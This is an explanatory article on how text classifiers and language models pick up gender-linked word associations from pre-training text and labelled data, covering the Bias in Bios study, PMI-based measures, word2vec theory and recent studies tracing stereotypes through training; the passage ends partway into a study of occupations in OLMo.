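# How text classifiers inherit misleading word associations from pre-training text, and how these can be detected

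## What is an inherited lexical shortcut?

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed list. Some classifiers separate spam from ordinary email, some flag abusive comments, and some infer a person's occupation from their online biography. Developers usually train a classifier rather than write its rules by hand. They collect texts whose labels they already know, and a training algorithm adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its outputs match most of those labels.

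A lexical shortcut is a decision rule that relies on the presence of particular words instead of on what the task is about. Classifiers can learn such rules because anything that statistically separates the labels can become part of how they decide. For example, most of the nurses in a large collection of online biographies are women, so the word "she" is evidence for the label "nurse", even though the pronoun doesn't describe a nurse's work.

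Some of these word associations may predate the classifier. Before giving a language model any particular task, developers pre-train it on a very large text corpus, typically by making it predict words from the words around them. The model then encodes each word or text as a list of numbers, called its representation. Words that occur in similar surroundings tend to get similar representations. To turn the model into a downstream classifier, a developer adds an output layer, which converts a representation into one score per label, and trains that layer on labelled examples. The developer can freeze the pre-trained parameters or let this training adjust them too, which is called fine-tuning. With recent models, developers can also skip the labelled examples and describe the task in a prompt.

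Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) explain in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* that a classifier can use the relationships between words that pre-training extracted from the corpus, but may also inherit the corpus's unintended biases. An inherited lexical shortcut is a shortcut based on a word association that entered the system during pre-training. Someone who inspects only the labelled examples may never find it.

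### Predicting occupations from biographies

Much of the research on the subject goes back to *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). The researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. Sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 yielded 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The researchers took the correct label from each biography's opening sentence, then removed that sentence so that a classifier had to predict the occupation from the rest. In their invented example, Nancy Lee is a registered nurse, and the classifier receives only the later sentences, which mention her degree and her experience in weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes.

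They labeled each person as male or female based on the pronouns in the biography. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) lists this binary treatment of gender among the field's main weaknesses. It also limits what results on these biographies can show about people outside the two categories.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared three ways of representing a biography. A bag of words records which words occur but not their order, and involves no pre-training. The word-embedding version replaces each word with a pre-trained vector from fastText, a published collection of word vectors, and averages the vectors. The recurrent neural network starts from the same vectors but processes them in sequence, and an attention mechanism assigns each word a weight in the final representation.

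To measure bias they used the true-positive-rate gap. For a gender g and an occupation y, the true-positive rate is the share of people of that gender who really have that occupation and whom the classifier labels correctly:

TPR(g, y) = P(Ŷ = y | G = g, Y = y)

Gap(g, y) = TPR(g, y) − TPR(~g, y)

Here Y is the true occupation, Ŷ the predicted one, G the person's gender and ~g the other gender. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test biographies. The bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of −16.5 percentage points for women, so women made up only 11.6% of the surgeons it recognised. A recruiter who used this classifier to find surgeons would start from a pool even more male than the surgeons in the biographies. Whenever the under-represented gender in an occupation also has the lower true-positive rate, its share among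 the correctly recognised people must be lower than its share in the occupation. In a simulation where the people recognised in one round became the candidates for the next, imbalances grew with every round.

Surgeons were no exception. Across the 28 occupations, the higher the share of women, the more the gap favoured women, and this held for every representation:

| Representation | Correlation of gap with share of women | Same, after removal of names and pronouns | Predictions that change after a swap of gender words |
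|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Averaged word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

The last column comes from the study's most direct test, in which the researchers deleted first names, swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she", and left the rest of each biography unchanged. A person's job does not depend on the pronoun, so if the prediction changes, at least one of the two predictions is wrong. Of the female rappers whom the bag-of-words classifier labelled correctly only after the swap to male words, it had originally labelled 14.7% as "model".

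Researchers still use the biographies and the true-positive-rate gap, but newer work shows that the result depends heavily on how the gaps are aggregated. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, on a reduced version of the dataset. The overall difference in true-positive rates between men and women was 6.05 points, while the root mean square of the gaps across occupations was 28.5. Presumably gaps that favour women in some jobs offset gaps that favour men in others. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tests 16 open models on 30,000 of the biographies with a different measure, the total variation distance between the occupations predicted for women and those predicted for men. The two measures aren't interchangeable, because men and women in the biographies hold different jobs. A perfect classifier would therefore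 have a distance above zero but a true-positive-rate gap of zero in every occupation.

#### Scrubbing and proxy words

To hide gender from the classifiers, De-Arteaga and colleagues "scrubbed" the biographies, deleting each person's first name and the words "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms", and then retrained the classifiers. Overall accuracy stayed roughly the same and the gaps shrank, but for some occupations they remained very large. As the table shows, the gaps still followed the gender balance of the occupation.

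To measure how much information about gender remained in the scrubbed texts, the researchers trained new classifiers to predict gender from them. They used a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations, so that occupation could not help predict gender and guessing would be right half the time. A bag-of-words classifier reached 65.5% accuracy and a recurrent network 68.2%. The words with the highest attention weights in the network were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". These are proxy words, which make one gender more likely without being the subject's name or pronoun. In all 28 occupations, the occupation classifier put more weight on "women" when its training texts lacked pronouns than when they had them. Attention weights are only indirect evidence of what a network relies on, but this shift is what one would expect if the network had replaced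 the missing pronouns with the next best signal. A longer deletion list would hardly solve the problem, because a great many words correlate with gender to some degree.

The study also gives two reasons not to equate a gap with a shortcut. First, the network gave weight to "women" even in occupations with little or no gap, so a classifier can use gender without producing a measurable disparity. Second, men and women in the same occupation may specialise or describe themselves differently, so a classifier that used only job-related words could still recognise one group more often. The true-positive-rate gap measures a difference in outcomes, so establishing which words caused it requires other evidence.

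### What makes a correlation spurious

Most people would say that a classifier should use "surgery" to recognise surgeons and should not use "he". The unwanted kind of link is usually called a "spurious correlation", a term that is hard to define. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the problem in machine learning, gives the standard statistical definition: two variables appear related, but the relationship is coincidental or due to an external variable that influences both. Machine-learning researchers seldom apply that test. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) coded 287 papers by their reasons for objecting to a correlation. Only 12 papers (4%) used a causal definition. In 44% of papers, the objection was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it is harmful,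 and in 18% that a human would not use it. Many papers gave more than one reason.

For present purposes the objections come down to causation, stability and legitimacy, and on the biographies they come apart.

Gender influences both the pronoun in a biography and, through the social processes that steer men and women into different jobs, the person's occupation. The pronoun and the occupation therefore correlate without either causing the other, which makes the link between them spurious in the statistical sense. It is less clear whether the link between gender itself and occupation is spurious, since gender plausibly does have a causal influence on occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues test what a classifier would predict if the same biography used the other gender's pronouns. They are careful to note that this doesn't show what it would predict if the person had been of the other gender,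 since much else in that person's life and biography would then differ too.

The causal test also depends on the direction of cause and effect. Removing either "surgery" or "he" from a biography leaves its subject's profession unchanged, so on a naive reading of the test, every word would be spurious. Eisenstein (2022) points out in *Informativeness and Invariance* that when the label comes first and shapes the text, one can instead examine which features of the text would change if the label did. If a surgeon had become a lawyer instead, their biography would have different verbs and employers but the same pronouns.

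Whether the link between gender and a profession is stable depends on the profession and on where the classifier is used. The test biographies come from the same crawls as the training biographies, so the link between "she" and "nurse" holds in both, and a classifier that uses it scores higher on an ordinary accuracy test. Elsewhere the link between gender and a profession can reverse. According to the OECD, women made up over 70% of doctors in the Baltic countries in 2023 and around 25% in Japan and Korea. Treating "she" as evidence against "physician" would therefore make a classifier more accurate in Korea but less accurate in Latvia. Bell and Wang observe that most nurses worldwide are women, so the correlation between women and nursing reflects a stable fact about the world. An objection based only on instability would not apply to a classifier that used "she" to identify nurses.

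In that case, the objection has to be about whether using the correlation is legitimate. The correlation is real and will probably hold next year, but a male nurse still has good reason to object if a recruitment tool overlooks him because of his pronouns. Whether such an objection succeeds depends on what the classifier is for. A historian who wanted only the best estimate of how many nurses appear in an archive might see no problem with using pronouns.

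#### Is every single-word correlation suspect?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a definition that would avoid these judgements. In *Competency Problems*, they argue that in a language-understanding task all correlations between a single word and a label are spurious. They define a competency problem as a task in which p(y | xᵢ), the probability of label y given that word xᵢ is present, is the same for every label. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It predicts a positive review, but a competent reader knows that it can follow a negation or be sarcastic, and so judges the whole sentence. A model that relies on the word alone has learned how reviewers tend to choose their words. Gardner and colleagues concede that this is useful to anyone who only wants accurate labels, but they are concerned with testing whether a machine understands language.

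They also explain why real datasets violate the condition. Suppose that examples containing a certain word are equally often positive and negative, but that the people who compile the dataset discard a negative example containing it with probability r. All the positive examples survive and a fraction 1 − r of the negative ones, so the share of positives among the survivors is 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.5 that is two thirds. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share where it is and only makes the imbalance easier to detect. This suggests a statistical test. If a word occurs n times and a fraction p̂ of those occurrences carry a given label, one computes

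z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is the fraction expected if the word were uninformative. A common word can fail with a small imbalance, which a ranking by pointwise mutual information (the logarithm of how much more often two things co-occur than chance would predict) tends to miss. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, very many words failed. The imbalances mattered to a model, too. When the researchers gave an SNLI classifier single words as input, words with high z-scores for a class received a probability for that class 7.9% to 14.7% higher on average than words with low scores.

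On this view, "surgery" is as suspect in the biographies as "she", which is a strange result for anyone building an occupation classifier. Eisenstein uses a small artificial language to show why the two kinds of word should be treated differently. Every sentence in it names a food and expresses an opinion. Positive sentences about pizza and negative sentences about sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the two opposite combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. If α is 0.5, three quarters of the sentences about pizza are positive, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any one sentence doesn't change its sentiment. Eisenstein argues that the words to worry about are those that, like "pizza", are informative about the label but can be changed without changing it, because people's tastes in food can easily differ in another population.

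"Delicious", by contrast, predicts positive sentiment unless negated sentences ("isn't delicious") are just common enough to cancel the effect. For the label to be independent of every individual word in this language, α must be zero and negation must occur in exactly half the positive sentences and half the negative ones. Natural text is unlikely to meet these conditions, and their number grows with the grammar. Even when they are met, changing "delicious" to "disappointing" still reverses a sentence's sentiment. A word can therefore be relevant without correlating with the label, or correlate with it without being a shortcut.

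Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, reach a compatible position using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that inserting the word would produce the label in an example that had neither. A director's name in a film review scores low on both and is irrelevant to the label. The word "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a good model must use it, but only together with other words. "Surgery" belongs in the same category as "not", since it appears in Nancy Lee's biography and she is a nurse. A classifier that predicted "surgeon" from "surgery" alone would be taking a shortcut, even though the word is relevant.

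This seems to settle the dispute in Eisenstein's favour for practical classifiers. Counting can identify suspect features, and the test of Gardner and colleagues is a good way to count, but deciding which features matter takes knowledge of the task. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) also relies on such knowledge in its account of invariance tests, which change a property that an analyst believes is causally irrelevant to the label and check whether the prediction changes. The most useful definition of a spurious correlation here is a statistical link between a feature and a label that the task gives no good reason to rely on. Pronouns in the biographies are easy to judge, but a proxy word such as "women" may not be, since it can reveal the subject's gender in one biography and refer to a physician's patients in another.

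### Corpus, labelled data and world

Researchers can clearly identify a spurious correlation without knowing where the classifier learned it. The association between women and nursing exists in the labour market, in the general text on which developers pre-train models, and in the labelled biographies. These three are easy to confuse because the association runs in the same direction in each.

How often texts mention a kind of situation can differ considerably from how often it occurs in the world, which Stańczak and Augenstein describe as reporting bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that the people in their dataset of online biographies are not a random sample of the workforce. Prost and colleagues give counts by occupation for the same dataset, though their column headings are evidently reversed. With the headings corrected, women account for 91% of the nurses, 49% of the physicians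 and 15% of the surgeons. A classifier trained on the biographies learns from these proportions, whether or not they match those in hospitals.

The founding experiment therefore does not by itself demonstrate inheritance. The bag-of-words classifier had no pre-trained component, yet its gaps followed the gender balance of occupations about as closely as those of the other two classifiers, so the labelled biographies were enough to produce the effect. A larger share of predictions changed with averaged embeddings, but this is weak evidence of inheritance because the recurrent network used the same fastText vectors and changed the fewest predictions. The influence of the pre-training text is also hard to separate from that of the labelled data, because both come from different parts of Common Crawl.

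One observation in the study's appendix does point to pre-training. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a recurrent network on labelled biographies that had been scrubbed, so that "she" never occurs in them, and then ran it on biographies with the pronouns left in. The network gave "she" a good deal of attention, more than the network trained with pronouns did. The researchers attribute this to the embeddings. The fastText vector for "she" presumably resembles the vectors of words such as "woman" and "mother", which the scrubbed biographies did contain, so what the network had learned about those words carried over to "she".

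In this example, the model learns from pre-training that "she" and "mother" are related, and from the labelled biographies to link such words to particular occupations. An experiment by Prost and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained a similar recurrent network on the biographies using frozen GloVe vectors, another published set of word embeddings, and found an average true-positive-rate gap of 0.091. When they removed the gender component from all the vectors and kept the labelled data and architecture the same, the gap fell to 0.069, with almost no loss of accuracy. About a quarter of the gap therefore depended on gender information in the pre-trained vectors. The result does not show whether GloVe also supplied an association between women and nursing, or only a clear signal of gender that the network learned to link to occupations from the labelled biographies.

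Inferring one source from another is no safer with larger language models. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied OLMo 3, a model family whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and the intermediate versions. They had the model write short life stories about people with a given occupation and no stated gender, and used a second model to determine which gender each story assumed. After pre-training alone, the model made characters female more often than US labour statistics would suggest for nearly all of 84 occupations. It was then fine-tuned on about 2.1 million examples of instructions and responses. In those examples, most of 15 selected occupations appeared mainly with men, and female words overall outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%. Yet after this stage the odds of a female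 character were 2.31 times as high as before. Neither the labour market nor the counts in the fine-tuning data would have predicted the model's behaviour. The ordering of occupations changed less, and carpenters and mechanics were the least likely to be women at every stage.

These were stories, and a classifier fine-tuned on a narrow task may keep less of what its pre-trained model contained, but the same method applies. To show that a shortcut is inherited, one has to vary the pre-training while holding the labelled data fixed, or find the association in the model before fine-tuning it on any labelled data.

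## How do word counts in pre-training text become associations in a model?

A language model receives only text during pre-training, so its associations with "nurse" depend on how people use the word in that text. The simplest way to describe that use is to count words, but some counts are weak evidence of association.

### Frequency, co-occurrence and chance

A word's frequency is the number of times it occurs in a corpus. Its co-occurrence count with a second word is the number of times the two appear close together, which can mean within two words of each other or anywhere in the same document, depending on the study. Two words are associated if they co-occur more often than they would by chance, so neither number alone measures association. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) reports that "he" occurs 11.8 million times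 in the 2021 English Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million times. Many words will therefore appear near "he" more often than near "she" even if they have nothing to do with men.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures this excess. For a word w and a context word c,

PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c))] = log [count(w, c) × N / (count(w) × count(c))]

where N is the total number of word pairs in the corpus. The PMI is zero if the two words meet exactly as often as chance predicts, positive if they meet more often and negative if they meet less often. To compare the genders, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, subtract one PMI from another:

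δ(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he") = log { [count(w, she) × count(he)] / [count(w, he) × count(she)] }

A positive score means the word leans towards "she". Both N and count(w) cancel, so the score doesn't depend directly on how common the word is. Valentini and colleagues point out that such a difference is also the logarithm of a ratio, which is how likely the word is to appear near "she" divided by how likely it is to appear near "he". *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs* (2026) uses the same ratio to compare the texts that models write about different groups.

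Some invented counts show how far the score can differ from the raw counts. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million word pairs, of which 300,000 involve "he", 100,000 involve "she", and 100,000 involve each word in the table. If words were paired at random, each word in the table would pair with "he" 300 times and with "she" 100 times, on average.

| Word | Times with "he" | Times with "she" | PMI with "he" | PMI with "she" | Score δ |
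|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| librarian | 600 | 600 | 0.69 | 1.79 | 1.10 |
| plumber | 900 | 100 | 1.10 | 0 | −1.10 |
| tenant | 900 | 300 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |

"Librarian" occurs equally often with "he" and "she", but "she" is only a third as common as "he" overall, so the word scores log 3 = 1.10 and counts as female-associated. "Plumber" scores −1.10 and counts as male-associated. "Tenant" occurs with "he" three times as often as with "she", but it has no gender association because "he" is three times as common overall.

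The score is unreliable for rare words. A word seen three times with "she" and once with "he" would score log 9 = 2.20, twice as much as "librarian", based on only four occurrences. A word that never occurs with one of the pronouns has no finite score, so some researchers add one to every count.

#### What a word-predicting model gains

Which of these facts would a model absorb if its only task were to predict words? Suppose it sees "librarian" in a sentence with a gap that must be either "he" or "she". Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually appeared, and the average penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the corpus. For "librarian" that means 50% each. The odds have two parts:

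log [P(she | w) / P(he | w)] = log [count(she) / count(he)] + δ(w)

The first term is the same for every word and equals −1.10 in the example. Adding the score gives 0 for "librarian", or even odds, and −2.20 for "plumber", or nine to one in favour of "he". A model that ignored "librarian" and predicted "he" with 75% probability would have an average penalty of 0.84 on these gaps, compared with 0.69 for one that used the word. Using "tenant" would not lower the penalty, because the overall frequencies already give the right odds. Training therefore rewards a model for learning how common the pronouns are and, separately, each word's excess over chance.

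When the pronoun is visible and the occupation is hidden, the same counts make "librarian" three times as likely after "she" as after "he". A bias test would therefore show a threefold difference for librarians if the model had to predict the occupation, but no difference if it had to predict the pronoun.

### From counts to word vectors

The link between PMI and what a model stores is clearest in word2vec, a word-vector training program that became popular in the 2010s. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) worked out what word2vec's main training method computes.

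The method gives every word one vector for its role as a word and another for its role as context. It collects real pairs of neighbouring words from the corpus. For each real pair, it creates k fake ones by keeping the first word and drawing context words at random according to their frequency. The predicted probability that a pair is real is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the dot product of the first word's word vector and the second word's context vector. Training adjusts the vectors to raise this probability for real pairs and lower it for fake ones.

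Over the whole corpus a given pair turns up as real count(w, c) times, and as fake about k × count(w) × count(c) / N times. Its contribution to the training objective is

count(w, c) × log σ(x) + k × [count(w) × count(c) / N] × log σ(−x)

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero shows that this is largest when eˣ equals the number of real occurrences divided by the number of fake ones. Therefore

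x = log [count(w, c) × N / (count(w) × count(c))] − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k

With k = 5, "librarian" and "she" make 600 real pairs and about 500 fake ones, so their ideal dot product is log 1.2 = 0.18. "Librarian" and "he" make 600 real pairs and about 1,500 fake ones, which gives log 0.4 = −0.92. The difference is 1.10, the same as the score in the table, because log k cancels. Word2vec learns PMI without being programmed to, because the best way to recognise a real pair is by how much more often the two words occur together than they would by chance.

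In matrix terms, the method approximates a table of PMI values by the product of two much smaller tables, one holding the word vectors and the other the context vectors. The approximation is exact only if the vectors are long enough for every dot product to take its ideal value independently of the others. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary from Wikipedia had 189,533 words, so the full table has almost 36 billion cells, and a few hundred numbers per word cannot reproduce them all. With 100 numbers per vector, training ended between 8% and 39% away from the best possible value of the objective, depending on k. With 1,000, it came within about 7%. Errors on frequent pairs worsen the objective more than errors on rare ones, so the vectors should follow PMI most closely for frequent pairs.

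This compression also spreads associations across words. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that such vectors keep the strongest patterns in a table very close to the PMI table. Those patterns tend to involve many words at once. For example, the months form a circle in calendar order in both word vectors and large language models. When the team removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics and recomputed the word vectors, the months still formed a circle. Other words had preserved the order, since "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" appears more often with "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but number words did not help.

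If gender behaves like the seasons in this respect, deleting every sentence that contains both "nurse" and "she" would leave much of the association in place, because "nurse" would still share contexts with "her", "mother" and other words that resemble "she". Karkada and colleagues studied time and place rather than gender, but their account fits the observation from *Bias in Bios* that a network trained on biographies without pronouns still gave weight to "she" when the word appeared in later input. Their account also shows a limit of the PMI score, which is based only on how often two words appear together, while vectors can link words that seldom or never do.

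### Models that process whole sentences

Word2vec gives each word a single vector, while contextual models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, compute a new representation of each word in each sentence. Their training tasks are still closely related. One version of word2vec predicts a hidden word from the average of the vectors of the surrounding words. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) treats this as a special case of BERT's task, with one hidden word and a plain average in place of the network that processes the context. In both tasks, a model lowers its penalty by raising the odds of "she" when "librarian" appears in the context.

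Most current language models instead predict the next word, using an architecture called the transformer. Their connection with word counts is clearest early in training. At the start, the model gives every word in its vocabulary roughly the same probability, so the first adjustments to its parameters depend on how the actual frequencies in the text differ from these uniform probabilities. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) prove, for a simplified transformer, that the parameters stay close to combinations of a few corpus statistics during this phase. One is how often a word directly follows another. A second is how much two words tend to follow the same words, which links "happy" with "sad" and "excited". A third is how often one word appears anywhere before another in the text, which links "fish" with "pond".

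The researchers trained a three-layer model of this kind on short children's stories and compared its parameters with the predicted ones using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction. With a small learning rate, the similarity never fell below 0.998 in the first 100 passes through the data. With a rate ten times larger, it was still above 0.7 at the end. In Pythia-1.4B, a full-scale model trained on general text, the agreement was very strong early on and then weakened gradually, beginning in the earlier layers. Such a model seems to learn simple co-occurrence first and build on it later.

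These early statistics differ somewhat from PMI. For directly adjacent words, the statistic is P(i) × P(j | i) − P(i)/V, where V is the vocabulary size. It compares how often word j follows word i with a uniform guess, rather than with how common j is overall, so frequent words influence the parameters more than they would under PMI.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same process in stereotypes. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one expression, such as a sentence describing Italy as full of lazy people and the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy". For each pair, they used PMI within 40 words to calculate how much more strongly the stereotyped wording was associated with the group in a sample of the model's training text. They then tested whether this difference correlated with the model's preference for the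 stereotyped sentence, after adjusting for word frequencies and sentence length. In two models of about a billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Pythia, there was no correlation before training. From step 2,000 onwards the correlation was consistently positive and significant, and in OLMo 2 later training stages largely preserved it. OLMo 2's preference for stereotypes rose most sharply within the first 7% of pre-training, alongside its general ability to predict text. The result is correlational, but the timing fits the idea that models acquire stereotypes in the same way as other word associations.

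#### When the context leaves gender open

A contextual model doesn't have to rely on a word's average association if the rest of the sentence provides the information it needs. In *Using Artificial French Data to Understand the Emergence of Gender Bias*, Conti and Wisniewski (2023) trained a small transformer on 10,000 artificial sentences with French words, controlling how often each noun appeared as masculine or feminine. They then used a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's representations, to predict each noun's gender. When an article or adjective revealed the gender, the probe was almost always right, and the noun's usual gender in training hardly mattered. Without such a cue, the prediction leaned towards that usual gender. The probe predicted feminine 61% of the time for nouns that had been feminine in 75% of their gendered contexts, so the model had learned the association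 but not amplified it.

The overall balance of genders had much less effect. Conti and Wisniewski trained 20 models on each of several corpora whose noun phrases ranged from 50% to 10% feminine, and examined the models' guesses for nouns whose gender the training text never revealed. Some models strongly favoured the majority gender and others the minority, and the corpus's balance did little to predict which. Even when the data was perfectly balanced, some models strongly favoured one gender. The experiment concerns grammatical gender in a tiny artificial language, but it suggests that a model can learn the associations of individual words fairly faithfully while its guesses for words without such evidence are close to arbitrary.

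Belem and colleagues found something similar in 28 real language models. They had ChatGPT write short sentences around words with scores near zero, discarded any that contained a strongly gendered word, and compared the probabilities each model gave to the "he" and "she" versions of each sentence. They counted a model as neutral on a sentence if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. Across their tests, models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of sentences, and requiring the words' scores to be even closer to zero made little difference.

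A model that had learned the corpus faithfully should lean towards "he" on such sentences, because a word with a score of zero leaves the odds at the overall ratio of the pronouns, and large corpora usually contain more male pronouns than female ones. Belem and colleagues instead expected such a model to show no preference. The overall ratio does not explain the results, though. On the shortest sentences, one model from the MPT family favoured "she" by 58 percentage points, and Mixtral favoured "he" by 52. The researchers searched for other patterns in the sentences and found none. PMI can account for differences between words within a model, but apparently not for which pronoun a model prefers when the words favour neither.

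### How frequency distorts measured bias

Most researchers who measure gender associations in word vectors use the vectors instead of the word counts. They take the average cosine similarity between a word and a list of female words such as "she" and "daughter" and subtract its average similarity to a list of male words. A positive result is supposed to mean that the word is associated with women in the corpus.

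Valentini and colleagues showed that this number also depends on how common the word is. In vectors from word2vec and from GloVe, a similar method, very frequent words tended to come out as male. GloVe also made rare words come out as female. To test whether frequent words came out as male because people use common words more in connection with men, the researchers shuffled all the words of Wikipedia at random five times and trained new vectors on the results. Shuffling preserves every word's frequency but destroys its context, so no word can have a genuine gender association. Frequent words still came out as male, with large effects for words that occur more than about 10,000 times. A measure based on PMI showed no clear dependence on frequency, although it had a slight male skew throughout.

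A follow-up paper, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022), helps explain the effect. The vectors of frequent words resemble one another more than other vectors do, even when trained on shuffled text. Since "he" is more frequent than "she", a common word tends to be closer to "he" whatever it means. In all 78 combinations of method and settings that the researchers tried, the similarity of two words depended on their frequencies.

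They also deleted random sentences containing "he" from Wikipedia until the word's count fell from about 12 million to 10,000, while "she" remained almost as common as before. Random deletion leaves the proportions in which "he" appears with other words roughly intact, so a sound measure of association should hardly change. With GloVe, however, the ranking of words from male to female could reverse. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" came out as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could come out as more male than "wrestler".

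This weakens any claim that a corpus associates a word with men when the only evidence is the position of the word's vector. The claim is safer if other words of the same frequency do not show the same association, or if the association disappears when the text is shuffled. Comparisons between corpora are especially prone to this error. If "she" becomes more common from one decade to the next, the measured bias of thousands of words can shift without any change in how writers describe women. Recent studies of larger models have begun to adjust for word frequency. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 12 language models, finds that abstract words have more masculine associations than concrete ones, and the average effect remains when word frequency is added to the regression.

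The distortion is an error only if the aim is to describe the text. A downstream classifier works with the vectors, which do place frequent words nearer to "he". It could in principle pick up a gender signal that no sentence in the corpus expressed, though these experiments did not test any classifiers.

### What besides frequency decides what a model learns

Counting how often two words appear together works well for plain facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked when a model represents a relation, such as the one between a country and its capital, linearly. A relation is linear if a single matrix and offset can convert the model's representation of any subject (France) into that of the matching object (Paris). To test this, they used the matrix to edit the representation of a subject and checked how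 often the model's answer changed to the intended one, for instance from "trumpet" to "guitar" as the instrument Miles Davis played.

The success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and objects co-occurred in the training text, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Relations were almost perfectly linear once the average number of co-occurrences between their subjects and objects passed a threshold, regardless of how far training had progressed. The threshold was about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. Below it, a model may still answer factual questions correctly. Stars and constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time. The edits, however, worked in only 44% of cases.

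These thresholds don't apply to gender stereotypes. Merullo and colleagues left out the association between pilots and men because "pilot" does not map to "man" in the way "France" maps to "Paris". A stereotype is a tendency with exceptions, so a model also has to learn when the stereotype doesn't hold.

Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, studied associations of this looser kind. They collected 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as airplanes and "fast", including some stereotypes about nationalities and genders. They count a pair as learned flexibly if context moves the model's predictions in the right direction. "Fast" should be more probable after "airplanes with strong engines are" than after "airplanes are", about equally probable for red airplanes, and less probable for airplanes with broken engines. For each pair, they calculated how many of these comparisons each model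 passed and related the result to the pair's PMI in the model's training text.

The relationship was weak. In Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, the correlation was close to zero. In those with a billion or more, it was between 0.07 and 0.14, and only the 12-billion-parameter model's correlation of 0.13 was statistically significant. In the newer OLMo 3 family, it was −0.08 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.09 for the 32-billion-parameter model, and neither was significant. PMI seems to matter more in larger models, but even in Pythia-12B it accounts for less than 2% of the variation between pairs. This is compatible with the results of Yahia and colleagues, who measured whether a model prefers the stereotype, not whether it can set it aside.

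How the training text expresses an association may matter more than word counts. Mun and colleagues sorted excerpts by whether they state the association outright, illustrate it with an individual, contradict it, or tie it to particular circumstances. OLMo 3's 32-billion-parameter model learned pairs better when more of the excerpts described circumstances that strengthen the association. In every model, pairs with more outright statements were learned less well, though not significantly. Blueberries and "rich in antioxidants" were among the worst-learned pairs despite a very high PMI, and two thirds of the excerpts about them just repeated the claim.

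To test cause and effect, the researchers trained models of 68 million parameters on children's stories into which they had inserted facts about invented groups, such as "valins", who are poor. A model that saw only outright statements applied the feature to irrelevant variations of the group in 90% of comparisons, but responded correctly to a strengthening context in just 3%. With text that tied the feature to circumstances, correct responses to a strengthening context rose to 62%, and application to irrelevant variations fell to 35%. A mixture of all types gave the best overall result, at 51%. The exact figures mean little, because the experiment used only two invented pairs and such small models. Even the model that saw only outright statements took some account of context. Like all the others, it gave the feature a lower probability in weakening contexts than in irrelevant ones in at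 least 86% of comparisons.

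## Do models' gender associations come from the corpus?

Researchers can trace a model's gender associations back to its training text only if they have access to both. Few developers publish the text, so much of this research relies on open models such as OLMo and Pythia. Some studies compare word counts in the corpus with what the model writes. Others change the corpus, retrain the model and check whether its behaviour changes.

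### Gendered words near 220 occupations

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How far can bias go?*, made such a comparison for the original 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and its training corpus, Dolma, which has about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved 100,000 documents and looked for sentences containing both the occupation and gendered words such as "she", "his" or "uncle". They discarded texts that mixed male and female words. They then gave the model the beginning of a sentence, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", and classified its continuations in the same way. They used 23 of these prompts, some flattering to the person and some critical.

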